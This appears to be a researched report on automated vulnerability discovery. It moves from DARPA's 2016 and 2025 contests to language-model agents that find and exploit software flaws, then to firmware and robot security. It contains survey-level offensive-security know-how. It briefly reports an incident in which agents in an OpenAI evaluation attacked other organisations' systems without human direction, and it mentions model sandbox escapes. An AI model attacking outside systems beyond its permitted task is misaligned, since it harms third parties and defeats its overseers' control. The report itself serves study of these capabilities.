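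In the qualifier, a machine that did nothing would have scored zero, because the security term of the score was zero unless a patch blocked at least one attack written by the service's author. The organisers dropped this test from the final, where they expected the machines to keep changing their programs until the authors' attacks no longer worked. Price and colleagues later thought keeping it might have given the teams more reason to defend their services. fuzyll considers the design sound and thinks the result shows how difficult the problem was. Both views seem reasonable. Nobody exploited 62 of the 82 services, so most patches protected against attacks that never came. Mechanical Phish patched almost everything, and Shellphish calculated that it would have won if it had patched each service only after attacking it.

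### How Mayhem won

Mayhem won even though it was idle for much of the final. It was taking too long to receive data, and fuzyll says it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. Other accounts put the start of the trouble earlier. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that Mayhem crashed more than halfway through. Nighswander (2017), who jokes about his bias in Mayhem's favour, says in *CGC Wrapup Video* that it began to degrade around round 30. Team Shellphish found that Mayhem's last successful attack was in round 49.

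fuzyll's round-by-round scores show the effect. By the end of round 37, Mayhem was 11,927 points ahead of the do-nothing machine, and it lost only 385 points of that lead over the remaining 58 rounds. Xandra was 8,829 points behind Mayhem at that point and had gained only 823 by the end, even though Mayhem was barely playing. A machine that did nothing lost very little because its rivals were exploiting so few services, while active machines kept losing points for their patches.

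Mayhem had built its lead by exploiting more services than its rivals and choosing its patches well. It exploited ten services in the first 49 rounds, more than any other machine had by then. In Davidson's breakdown, Mayhem gained 8,372 points from defence and Xandra gained 1,630, while the other five machines lost points by defending. Brumley explains that Mayhem tested each patch and might keep the original program if the patch slowed it by more than 5%, unless the program seemed to be under attack. Mayhem's low rankings for security and attack reflect the second half of the day. A machine earns attack points for each rival it exploits in each round, so one that stops attacking falls behind even if it exploited more services than most.

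### Fuzzing and symbolic execution together

Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found the other 33%, according to Brumley. Each bug is counted under the technique that finally triggered it, but symbolic execution had often reached a promising part of the program first and passed its input to the fuzzer. Trail of Bits saw the same pattern in the qualifier. Most crashes in its logs began with recorded traffic, which went to the fuzzer, then to symbolic execution, and then back to the fuzzer.

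This was a change from AEG, which had relied on symbolic execution for its search. Brumley writes that his group had considered symbolic execution the academically promising technique, but learned from the contest that it was a mistake to look for a single best method. The most successful search tool in the contest was AFL, a fuzzer that anyone could already download for free. By Team Shellphish's account, all seven finalists used it.

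### Against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the Capture the Flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that the winning machine could play against the human teams. Mayhem came last of the 15 teams. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the game, gives Mayhem 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, PPP. LegitBS recalculated these scores after discovering that its system had not rerun successful attacks in later rounds. Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during play, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

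Mike Walker of DARPA had predicted the result, saying "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, calls the machine competitive, while Davidson says human teams easily beat the machines. The scores alone aren't enough to show who is right. If the scoring carried over with the rest of the format, every team earned points for services that nobody exploited, so Mayhem's 63% of the winning score may overstate how well it did. The human teams were also playing a game that LegitBS describes as a drastic departure from earlier years, while Mayhem's builders had spent two years preparing for a similar one.

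Brumley says PPP's members suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of a program state too complicated for a person to follow. But he also says a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw that someone has programmed it to look for, while people can invent new kinds of attack.

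Shellphish, the only group to qualify for both contests, tried combining people and machine. At DEF CON, it let Mechanical Phish observe how its human members used each program and take their interactions as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the machine found more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found this way, and that it often reached flaws it could not have found alone. The people only had to use the program and get further into it than the fuzzer could.

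### What the contest could measure

After the final, DARPA (2016) quoted Walker as saying it had provided "clear proof of principle" for automated defence at machine speed. His claim is fair for some programs. Machines found flaws in software they had never seen, proved they were real and installed patches without human help. Davidson notes that they dealt with recreations of several famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes, but "missed many vulnerabilities". They did not reach DARPA's more ambitious stated goal of combining speed and scale with "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human experts".

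It is harder to say what each machine found by itself, because every machine could see the network traffic reaching its own team's services and could copy a rival's successful attack to use against the others. In *CGC Wrapup Video* (Aitel, 2017), Jordan Wiens confirms that this happened. Rubeus also added a decoy to its patched programs, an obvious overflow that could never run on the contest's hardware. Several rivals attacked the decoy, and some stopped using attacks that had been working. Dave Aitel complained that the scores gave so much weight to performance that he couldn't tell from them which flaws each machine could exploit. He wanted to know how many flaws only one machine had found, and how much the machines' discoveries overlapped. The final also did not measure how many planted flaws the patches would have stopped, because the organisers did not use the challenge authors' own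 attacks.

Design flaws counted only if they led to the right kind of memory error or leak. Yan's *Challenge Information* lists two kinds of flaw in a text adventure game. One is a stack overflow, and the other is a design flaw: the program uses a user's network address to decide whether to trust them. A machine that got past this check would have scored nothing unless it went on to control a crash or extract four bytes of the secret data.

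## Did the Cyber Grand Challenge predict what came next in ordinary software?

People who had built or studied the Cyber Grand Challenge machines soon published predictions about what such machines would and would not learn to do. We can check those predictions against a second DARPA contest and the AI agents of 2026, both of which involved ordinary desktop and server software. If the Cyber Grand Challenge was a poor guide even to that software, it is unlikely to be a good guide to robots.

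### What people expected

Brumley, who built Mayhem and mentored the human team PPP, credited machines with precision, brute force and scalability, and people with abstraction, intuition and creativity. By intuition he meant a sense of which part of a program deserves attention. His example of creativity was the timing attack, in which someone learns a secret from how long a program takes to respond. A person had to think of that attack before a machine could be programmed to look for it in every program in the world.

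This suggests that people will keep choosing where to look and inventing new attacks, while machines do the searching. Brumley also predicted that techniques working together are "always going to outperform any single technique". He hoped that anyone, not only a program's developers, would one day be able to check software for flaws.

Heelan expected people to stay involved for a different reason. He thought researchers had automated one easy case, the stack overflow, and he had found nobody working on web browsers or operating-system kernels. His own system split exploit writing into stages. A person could write a partial exploit, called a template, and a search program would fill in a missing part, such as the right arrangement of the heap. He tested a later version on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters. He wrote that the future of the field would "look more like template-based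 approaches than end-to-end solutions". He expected most steps to use methods borrowed from fuzzing, and those that need exact reasoning to use symbolic execution.

### Hiring people to help the machine

*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) tested how much human understanding could add. HaCRS stands for human-assisted cyber reasoning system. Security experts normally direct their tools, but here a program based on Mechanical Phish ran the search and assigned small jobs to hired people.

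In each job, a worker tried to make a program run code that no earlier input had reached. The worker saw a short description of the program, a window for typing input, and examples of earlier sessions. The worker also saw a list of messages that the program contained but had not yet printed, as hints of unexplored features. The system passed any useful input to its fuzzer, which altered the input in search of a crash.

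The test used 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, all of which a person could operate by typing text. Just over 300 people with no training in security took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Five computer science students also helped. Paying the online workers cost about $2,000 across all the experiments.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
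|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

People alone reached more code than the fuzzer but crashed only one program, presumably because they mostly used the programs as intended. Their inputs were useful starting points for the fuzzer. One program takes pizza orders and requires the customer to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings. Workers who knew how a pizza is made reached 52% of its code, compared with 19% for the automated methods. Another program stores song lyrics and rejects certain words. Its gloomy opening message prompted workers to type words that it rejects. A fuzzer that started from their inputs found the program's flaw within an hour, while one that started from machine-generated inputs did not.

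Adding people to the best automatic method raised the number of crashed programs from 36 to 56. The gain might have been smaller in the 2016 final, where each machine had thousands of recordings of normal use. In these tests, Mechanical Phish's fuzzer began with a single input, the word "fuzz". The researchers also tested only programs that suited people, about a third of the 250 that DARPA had commissioned, and they counted crashes rather than exploits.

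Still, the experiment showed that the machines could alter an input in millions of ways but lacked information about what a sensible input looked like. The paper concludes that human intuition "has not yet been replicated". In DARPA's next contest, language models did much of what the online workers had done.

### Seven systems and 143 hours

The AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023 with 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The targets were real projects written in C and Java, including the download tool curl, a library for reading PDF files, and Wireshark, a network analyser with almost five million lines of code. The organisers based most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that the systems' language models could not reproduce memorised answers. Each of the 48 scored challenges used a version of one project.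 In 32 of them, the organisers pointed the systems to a recent change in the code, and in the other 16 the systems had to search the whole project.

Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the teams together found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) in the final, up from 22 of 59 (37%) in the semifinal a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues count only 63 flaws in the final. DARPA's slides cover all 53 challenges, while the study covers only the 48 that the organisers scored, so the other seven flaws were presumably in the five unscored challenges. If all 54 flaws the teams found were in scored challenges, they found 86% of the flaws that could earn them points.

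The unscored challenges had no harness. One used the kernel of FreeRTOS, a small operating system for microcontrollers, and another used lwIP, networking code for devices with little memory. Both are common in embedded devices, so the contest has no score for the software most like what runs on a robot's smaller chips. The scored challenges came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, so they came with build tools and at least one harness. DARPA has since released a tool that writes harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest should require systems to write their own.

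All seven machines together exploited 24% of the services in 2016, but the rise to 77% overstates the progress. The later systems had the source code, needed only a crash or similar fault as proof, and ran for about 15 times as long, though they also searched far larger programs. The best single system also did much better. In 2016 the best machine exploited 15 of 82 services, while the later winner, Team Atlanta, scored 79.6 discovery points. Each proof earned at most two points, so that score required at least 40 proofs, though some may have been for flaws that nobody planted.

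The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in ten real projects, according to Zhang and colleagues. DARPA's slides list 18, but the organisers presented the slides before they had finished reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers. These flaws are better evidence than the planted ones, for the same reason that the unintended flaws of 2016 were. According to the slides, the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models.

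### What a fuzzer could find alone

To see how hard the 63 flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them after the contest. They gave it ideal conditions: 16 processor cores per harness, up to six hours per run, and only the harnesses that could reach a flaw. In three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

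The result for C is partly due to the contest's design. The organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, for example, easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to test patching there. Many of the Java programs needed inputs in a complicated format, which random changes tend to break. Several of their flaws also made the program run very slowly or use up its memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

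The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Some could be triggered only by a valid spreadsheet or a PDF file containing a form. Others could be reached only by input that passed a check on compressed or specially encoded text. In 15 of the 22 cases, the systems had seen a recent change to the code. Brumley's group also used a code change as a clue in 2008, but that change repaired a flaw, while these introduced the flaws to be found.

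Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra finds to language models. They reason that nearly all the teams ran a comparable fuzzer and only a few had improved it in other ways, yet most teams found flaws that the fuzzer missed. One team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to its fuzzer and still found several of these flaws. This is good evidence, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and the contest logs are too incomplete to trace most finds to one technique.

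Six of the seven teams used language models to write starting inputs for their fuzzers. Several also asked the models for inputs that would get past a branch where the fuzzer was stuck. HaCRS had used online workers for this, and the 2016 machines had used symbolic execution. Only Team Atlanta still used symbolic execution to help its fuzzer in 2025.

Fuzzing still worked well, though. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on it, used language models only in supporting roles, and earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, with 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. Theori, whose system gave language models the most freedom, earned the most points for flaws in Java. This fits the laboratory result, in which the fuzzer did well on C and badly on Java.

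Neither the fuzzer nor the contestants found several of the remaining flaws. Triggering two of them required an input that would produce the right value after encryption or similar arithmetic, and the language models kept making mistakes in the calculation. In one PDF program, an easily triggered flaw kept stopping the search before it reached others deeper in the code.

### The systems that kept running

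Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Much of its lead came because its system kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for the same flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed, finishing last with 9.6 points. Theori would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

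Even systems that were still running missed flaws for mundane reasons. Wireshark was so large that building it could fill a machine's disk. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once discarded correct answers. Shellphish's system had 53 components and used the widest range of techniques, but it came fifth and missed flaws that a basic fuzzer could find.

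Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Unlike fuzyll's do-nothing machine of 2016, it would have had to keep working, because a system that stopped during the 2025 contest earned no more points. The 2025 scores therefore reflect how long a system kept running as well as how well it found flaws. In both contests, the ranking is a poor guide to which methods found the most flaws.

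### Agents outside the contest

Contest results depend on targets that someone has prepared. In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) looked instead for evidence on real software. They used AI agents to collect and grade more than 50,000 sources, and two of the researchers reviewed each step of the resulting timeline. Their scale rates AI systems from those that contribute nothing to those that choose their own targets, and a system reaches a level only if most of the flaws it reports prove genuine.

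In early 2024, language models mostly performed single steps in a process that people had designed. Agents first found and confirmed real flaws without human intervention in mid-2025. The earliest example is XBOW, whose reports went to companies that pay to learn of flaws in their products. By June 2025, the companies had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. In August, another agent reached 97% on flaws in Android apps. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, found flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Outside firms assessed 1,752 of its findings and confirmed 90.6%.

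These percentages are the share of reports that were correct, so they are not comparable with the 77% from DARPA's contest, which is the share of known flaws that the systems found. Lbath and colleagues measured the share of correct reports because nobody knows how many flaws an agent misses in real software. Their figures also come from the best systems. The maintainers of curl confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, many of which were invalid and written with AI.

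The CVE list, the standard international catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 3% of the new entries name an AI system as the finder. Most entries don't say what tool the finder used, so AI's real share could be much larger, but Lbath and colleagues don't claim to know it. They also found that people who had never been credited before received 70% of the credits in 2026. If AI is the reason for these newcomers, Brumley's hope that anyone could check software seems to be coming true.

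An incident in July 2026 bears on his view that people would have to choose where to look. During an evaluation at OpenAI, agents attacked other organisations' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face and METR, two of the outside organisations involved in the aftermath, independently confirmed this.

### From finding flaws to writing exploits

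Like Mechanical Phish in 2016, early language-model agents found many more flaws than they could exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but Anthropic reports that the model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview in 2026, the model succeeded 181 times. In 29 other attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which is close to what the Cyber Grand Challenge accepted as proof. Firefox's developers had already fixed all of these flaws, and Anthropic did not ask the model to find them in this test.

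Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also judged Mythos Preview a big jump in exploit writing. Many of the tests first used to compare it with a rival were almost too easy for both models, so the difference became clear only when harder tests came out. Mythos Preview still failed on the hardest targets most of the time. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison of exploits for browser engines in which it completed 14% of its attempts, and GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, completed 12%. Later models improved again. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks.

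An AI model can still be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek, Claude Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the rate of the stronger Mythos 5 but is well behind in exploiting them. Anthropic says this gap is deliberate, since it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. In 2016, the gap existed because nobody knew how to close it.

Heelan later tested his own forecast. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter, and asked them for exploits under six sets of conditions, switching on various modern defences and ruling out some shortcuts. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. Those using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets of conditions, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 under four. Because Heelan supplied the flaw, the experiment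 measured only exploitation. QuickJS is also much smaller than a major browser's JavaScript engine. But interpreters and modern defences were among the problems he had listed as beyond the machines of 2016, and no person had to complete the exploits.

### A network without a planted route

The newest public tests go beyond single programs. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review, and the testers had not deliberately planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

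The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The mistake makes 12 out of 12 look somewhat better than it was, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result, given how badly the older model did.

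Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, comes closer to testing a consumer product. Irregular gave the model current off-the-shelf software and hardware and a security goal, with no planted flaw or known route to the goal. It measured a sharp increase in ability.

A tester who uses a public model may get much less help than the published results suggest. Opus 5, for instance, blocks requests to scan compiled programs for flaws, which was the basic task of the Cyber Grand Challenge. Anthropic's latest model comes in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model for organisations approved by the company. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports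 Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor.

### Which forecasts held

After the Cyber Grand Challenge, machines found more software flaws with less human help, as predicted. That prediction was almost certain to come true, and more specific ones had mixed results.

Brumley was right that combinations of techniques would do best, at least up to 2025. All seven finalists combined fuzzing with language models, and the winning team was willing to include any method that found something other methods missed. But his "always" was too strong. Shellphish combined more techniques than any other team and lost to teams with simpler systems, because each added part was another thing that could break.

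The division of labour between people and machines has held up less well. Agents can now decide which part of a large program to examine, and in the OpenAI incident they chose whom to attack. They can also write the kind of meaningful input that HaCRS relied on hired people to provide. Whether agents are creative in Brumley's sense is harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra had to work out its own route through Zero Energy, but combining known kinds of attack in a new order is a smaller achievement than inventing the timing attack. None of these tests required a new class of attack, so that part of his forecast remains open.

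Heelan diagnosed the problem with the 2016 machines better than he predicted the solution. He said that exploit writing takes several stages. An AI agent can work in stages by trying something, reading the result and changing its plan. Heelan did not foresee that one general-purpose system would handle every stage without templates or a person to fill in the missing parts.

The kinds of flaw also changed. Stack overflows dominated the 2016 final, but the scored flaws in 2025 belonged to 34 recognised types, including some that let outsiders read files they shouldn't or run commands. Part of the change came about because the organisers chose the targets in both contests. They also included only flaws that a machine could confirm by running an input through a harness, so the 2025 contest could not test whether agents recognise a missing password check.

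Mayhem, the 2016 winner, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, and only fuzzing was still widely used by the 2025 finalists. It remained the foundation and could find more than half of the scored flaws by itself. Symbolic execution had supplied a third of the bugs Mayhem found, but only one finalist in 2025 still used it. That finalist won, though Zhang and colleagues attribute the win to its reliability. Symbolic execution may yet return as a tool for agents to operate, as in *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution*. Language models did the most to extend what fuzzing could find, but they had no part in the 2016 contest, and nobody could have predicted their effect from its scores.

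## How does a consumer robot differ from the programs in the competitions?

Both DARPA contests gave the competing systems software that someone had already prepared for analysis. Nobody does this for a robot vacuum cleaner, so a tester has to extract its software, find a way to run or read it, and decide what would count as a flaw. Even the organisers of the second contest did not score their embedded targets because they lacked a harness.

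Researchers were automating this preparation before 2016, mostly for routers and other network equipment. Their results are a useful guide to how hard it might be for a robot, although a router has no motors and doesn't move.

### Getting the firmware

*A Large-Scale Analysis of the Security of Embedded Firmwares* (Costin, Zaddach and colleagues, 2014) was the first large-scale public study of firmware. The researchers wrote a program that collected more than 30,000 firmware images (files that each hold all of a device's firmware) from the websites of makers such as Samsung, Philips and Belkin, according to CIO's *Study finds firmware plagued by poor encryption backdoors*. They unpacked the images into 1.7 million smaller files and searched these without running them. They found 38 previously unknown flaws, affecting at least 693 images.

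Each flaw therefore turned up in about 18 images on average. Makers reuse components in many products, which makes flaws easier to find because a tester who finds one in a device can look for the same file in others. The 693 affected images are only about 2% of the collection, but a quick automated search can't show that the other 98% were safe.

This approach works only if the maker publishes its firmware. Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *FirmPilot*, started with a public list of 10,913 firmware images and found that 880 were no longer available. Of the 10,033 they could download, 1,675 failed when their system tried to unpack or register them. If a robot maker sends updates only to the robots themselves, the tester may have to open a robot and read its memory chip. This step makes discovery harder than in the contests, where the machines received each program over a network. The phone app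 is much easier to get because anyone can download it.

### Running it on another computer

Researchers test firmware at scale by running it on an ordinary computer that imitates the device (emulation, or rehosting). The Cyber Grand Challenge programs all used one type of processor, but embedded devices use several. Each type needs its own description of its instructions, and Mayhem's builders took almost a year to correct one. However, processor differences prevented emulation of only 498 of Shen and colleagues' 10,033 firmware images, about 5%.

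Missing hardware is a bigger obstacle. A router's startup program may read the name of its network port from a memory chip that keeps settings when the power is off. An emulator lacks that chip, so the lookup fails and the router's web server never starts. Problems like this, which appeared only once the firmware was running, stopped 2,604 images, or 26%.

FIRMADYNE, a 2016 system co-authored by Brumley, was an early attempt to automate emulation. It unpacks a firmware image, identifies the processor the image needs, and uses fixed templates to start it and connect it to a network. FirmAE, from 2020, improved the templates by adding default values for missing settings and better guesses about the network.

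FirmPilot replaces the templates with AI agents. It starts the firmware, collects the error messages and looks for what is missing. One agent searches the web for information about the device, and another plans the order of repairs. Three more propose changes to the startup files, the stored settings and the network connection. Ordinary software applies the changes, restarts the firmware and checks whether it responds. Each firmware image gets 40 minutes and at most three rounds of planning.

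Shen and colleagues counted a success if the emulated device's web page responded in any recognisable way, even with a password prompt. They also tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same files and time limit.

| System | FirmAE's own test set (1,122 images) | Larger collection (10,033 images) |
|---|---|---|
| FirmAE | 79.4% | 25.5% |
| FirmPilot | 82.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude Code | not tested | 5.4% |

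As with the early exploit generators, the success rate depends heavily on the choice of targets. FirmAE's templates suited its own test set, and the original result made emulation look almost solved. On the larger collection, FirmAE's success rate fell by two thirds, and for D-Link devices it fell from 88% to 7%.

The agents doubled FirmAE's rate on the larger collection. When Shen and colleagues replaced the planning agent with a fixed order of repairs, the number of successes fell by 2,472 from 5,256, because a repair often works only after another one. Claude Code read about 290 times as much text per image as FirmPilot and still did much worse. Every agent in the study ran on the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the result is evidence that this model needed a specialised system around it, but a stronger model might not.

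Even 52% is probably too high for robots. The collection came from makers of network equipment, and the test required only a working web page. A lawnmower's main computer also relies on a laser scanner, satellite positioning and motor controllers that respond to its messages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that FirmPilot doesn't fully imitate such attached hardware.

### Errors that cause no crash

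Even if the firmware runs, a fuzzer may miss an input that overwrites memory. On a desktop computer, the operating system usually stops a program that accesses memory outside its own area, and the fuzzer detects the crash. Many small chips lack this protection, so the device keeps running with a wrong value in memory and the fuzzer records a normal run.

Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* that traditional testing methods rely on crashes that the tester can observe. A later paper, *Discovery and Identification of Memory Corruption Vulnerabilities on Bare metal Embedded Devices*, explains that this reliance on visible crashes is a severe problem for "bare-metal" firmware, which runs without an operating system. A fuzzer may trigger a flaw in such firmware without detecting it. Muench and colleagues proposed six simple checks that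 make these errors visible, but the checks require extra information about the firmware.

This makes discovery harder on some robots than on others. Programs on the lawnmower's Linux computer should crash much as desktop programs do. On smaller chips, such as the window cleaner's or those in the exoskeleton's motor controllers, a fuzzer could easily miss memory corruption. The rules of the 2016 final would have made this worse, since one of the two accepted proofs was a controlled crash.

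Embedded devices are also slow. Yun, Rustamov and colleagues list limited computing resources, varied processors and the difficulty of detecting crashes among the main obstacles in *Fuzzing of Embedded Systems*. A contestant in 2016 could run hundreds of copies of a program at once, while someone testing a real robot usually has one or two robots to work with.

### Putting the robot back where it started

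A fuzzer needs to start each run from the same state, or there is no way to tell which input caused a fault. On a computer, restarting a program takes a fraction of a second. A robot lawnmower that has driven across a garden has to drive back, and by then its battery is lower and its map has changed.

A robot's inputs are also harder to enumerate. *RoboFuzz* (Kim and Kim, 2022) describes the input space as being as big as the physical world, because the robot reacts to everything its sensors detect. Its fuzzer runs the software on a real robot and in a simulator and looks for differences between the two. Simulators solve the reset problem, but someone has to build one that behaves enough like the robot.

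A robot's physical state makes memory corruption and control errors harder to find, especially when they depend on movement or a long series of events. It has little effect on finding missing password checks, because a tester may need only one attempt to discover that the robot accepts commands from any phone nearby.

### Agents that read firmware

If emulation fails, a tester can still read the firmware without running it. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FirmHive, a system built for this purpose. A firmware image can contain thousands of files, and one flaw may involve a web page, a script and a compiled program. A single agent working through these files tends to lose information it read earlier.

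FirmHive begins with one agent, which looks at the top-level folders and starts a new agent for each promising folder. Those agents start others for individual files, and the file agents start more to examine procedures inside compiled programs. Each agent receives a narrow task and reports to the agent that started it. A shared database lets the system connect findings from different files. The hardest task was to trace data from an outside source, such as a web request, to an operation where it could do damage. This typically took around 250 agents, 2.3 hours and 17 million tokens (words or parts of words) per firmware image.

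The test of FirmHive used 49 firmware images from four makers of network devices. FirmHive raised 1,802 alerts, compared with 1,109 for Mango and 644 for SaTC, two leading conventional tools. About two thirds of FirmHive's alerts were for the kinds of flaw that Mango looks for in compiled programs. Another 404, including some for ways to get around a login, were in scripts, web pages and similar files, which the conventional tools do not examine.

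Perhaps 1,280 of FirmHive's 1,802 alerts are real vulnerabilities, though Zhang, Chen and colleagues call all of them vulnerabilities in their summary. They checked a random sample of 200 by hand and confirmed 142, or 71%. They judged 42 to be wrong and don't explain the remaining 16. They also checked 100 findings that FirmHive had rejected, and 26 were real. Nobody knows how many flaws it never examined. The researchers counted a flaw even if an attacker would need access to the Wi-Fi network and a valid login. They describe examining the alerts rather than attacking the devices, whereas both DARPA contests required an input that worked.

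With the same language model and tools, a single agent raised 1.1 alerts per firmware image, while FirmHive raised 36.8. But the single agent stopped after about six minutes and used about one eightieth as many tokens, so it used fewer tokens per alert. FirmHive's main advantage was that it kept searching for longer. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help to do that.

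*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) found some of the same limits when an agent searched the firmware of small embedded systems for flaws. The agent first identified the open-source components that the firmware probably contained. It could not keep everything it had read in memory, and its notes became inconsistent. It also reported an encryption flaw because the firmware contained blank Bluetooth keys. Those keys may be harmless if the device replaces them when it starts, so someone has to check the finding. The researchers concluded that agents could not pinpoint flaws correctly unless people told them what validation was required.

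Most of these systems look for the same kind of flaw as the contest machines did. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes FirmHive and two similar tools, FirmAgent and LIVA, as searching for mistakes in how firmware handles input. FirmAgent even starts with a fuzzer, which finds where outside data enters, and then has agents follow that data. But a user can make an agent look for another kind of flaw by changing its instructions. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked FirmHive to find passwords and other secrets left in the firmware, it reported about ten per firmware image.

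### A flaw in three places

Each contest program contained its own flaw, whereas the flaw in a connected robot may lie in how the device, the phone app and the maker's servers interact. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) describes how hackers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in several US cities in 2024, shouting slurs through the speakers and chasing pets. Ecovacs protected the robots with a PIN, but only the app checked it, not the server or the robot.

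A tester who read only the app would find a working PIN check, and one who read only the robot's firmware would find that it correctly obeyed its server. The mistake becomes obvious only to someone who looks at all the parts and asks which of them should reject unauthorized users. This makes it much harder to find with a tool that analyses one program at a time. An AI agent has less difficulty because it can read the app, watch the network traffic and compare the two.

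Consumer robots also pose a legal obstacle, because buying one does not give the owner the right to attack the maker's servers. In the contest, machines were allowed to attack everything they could reach.

### What ROS 2 adds

*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) names iRobot among the companies that have adopted ROS 2. By default, ROS 2 components exchange messages as plain text. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) explains that anyone who can join their network can also send messages, call functions and change settings.

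ROS 2 makes a tester's work easier because its code and its tools for listing and reading messages are public. On a robot with the maker's own private system, the tester first has to work out what the messages mean. Even with ROS 2, the tester has to reach the robot's internal network, which a well-designed robot may not expose outside its case.

ROS 2's optional security layer is called SROS2. When it is on, each component has a digital certificate that proves its identity, and a signed file lists the topics it may publish or listen to. SROS2 also encrypts the messages. In the version that Macenski and colleagues describe, it can also prevent a component from discovering others that it has no permission to contact.

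The security layer takes work to set up. *SROS2* (2022), which presents the tools for doing so, says that the system's complexity leaves room for human error, for instance when someone distributes the permission files. The layer also adds overhead to each message. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) says this overhead matters for walking robots, whose control messages can arrive between 100 and 1,000 times a second. A maker under pressure to ship a product therefore has reasons to leave the layer off.

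Deng and colleagues found four vulnerabilities in the layer itself. They built a simplified mathematical model of how ROS 2 components communicate and wrote down the security rules that the system should obey. They then used a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events and looks for one that breaks a rule. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes one of the vulnerabilities, which let a component keep its access after the owner had withdrawn permission. Deng and colleagues confirmed the flaws on simulated and real robots, and the ROS 2 maintainers added the researchers' suggested mitigation.

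The attacker in this study already controlled one robot in a group. Most homes have only one robot, so the four flaws probably matter less to a consumer than whether the maker turned on the protection at all. The method is more relevant here than the flaws because it shows that a machine can find design flaws without relying on a crash, provided that people first state the rules. In this study, people also had to extract a manageable model from more than 500,000 lines of code.

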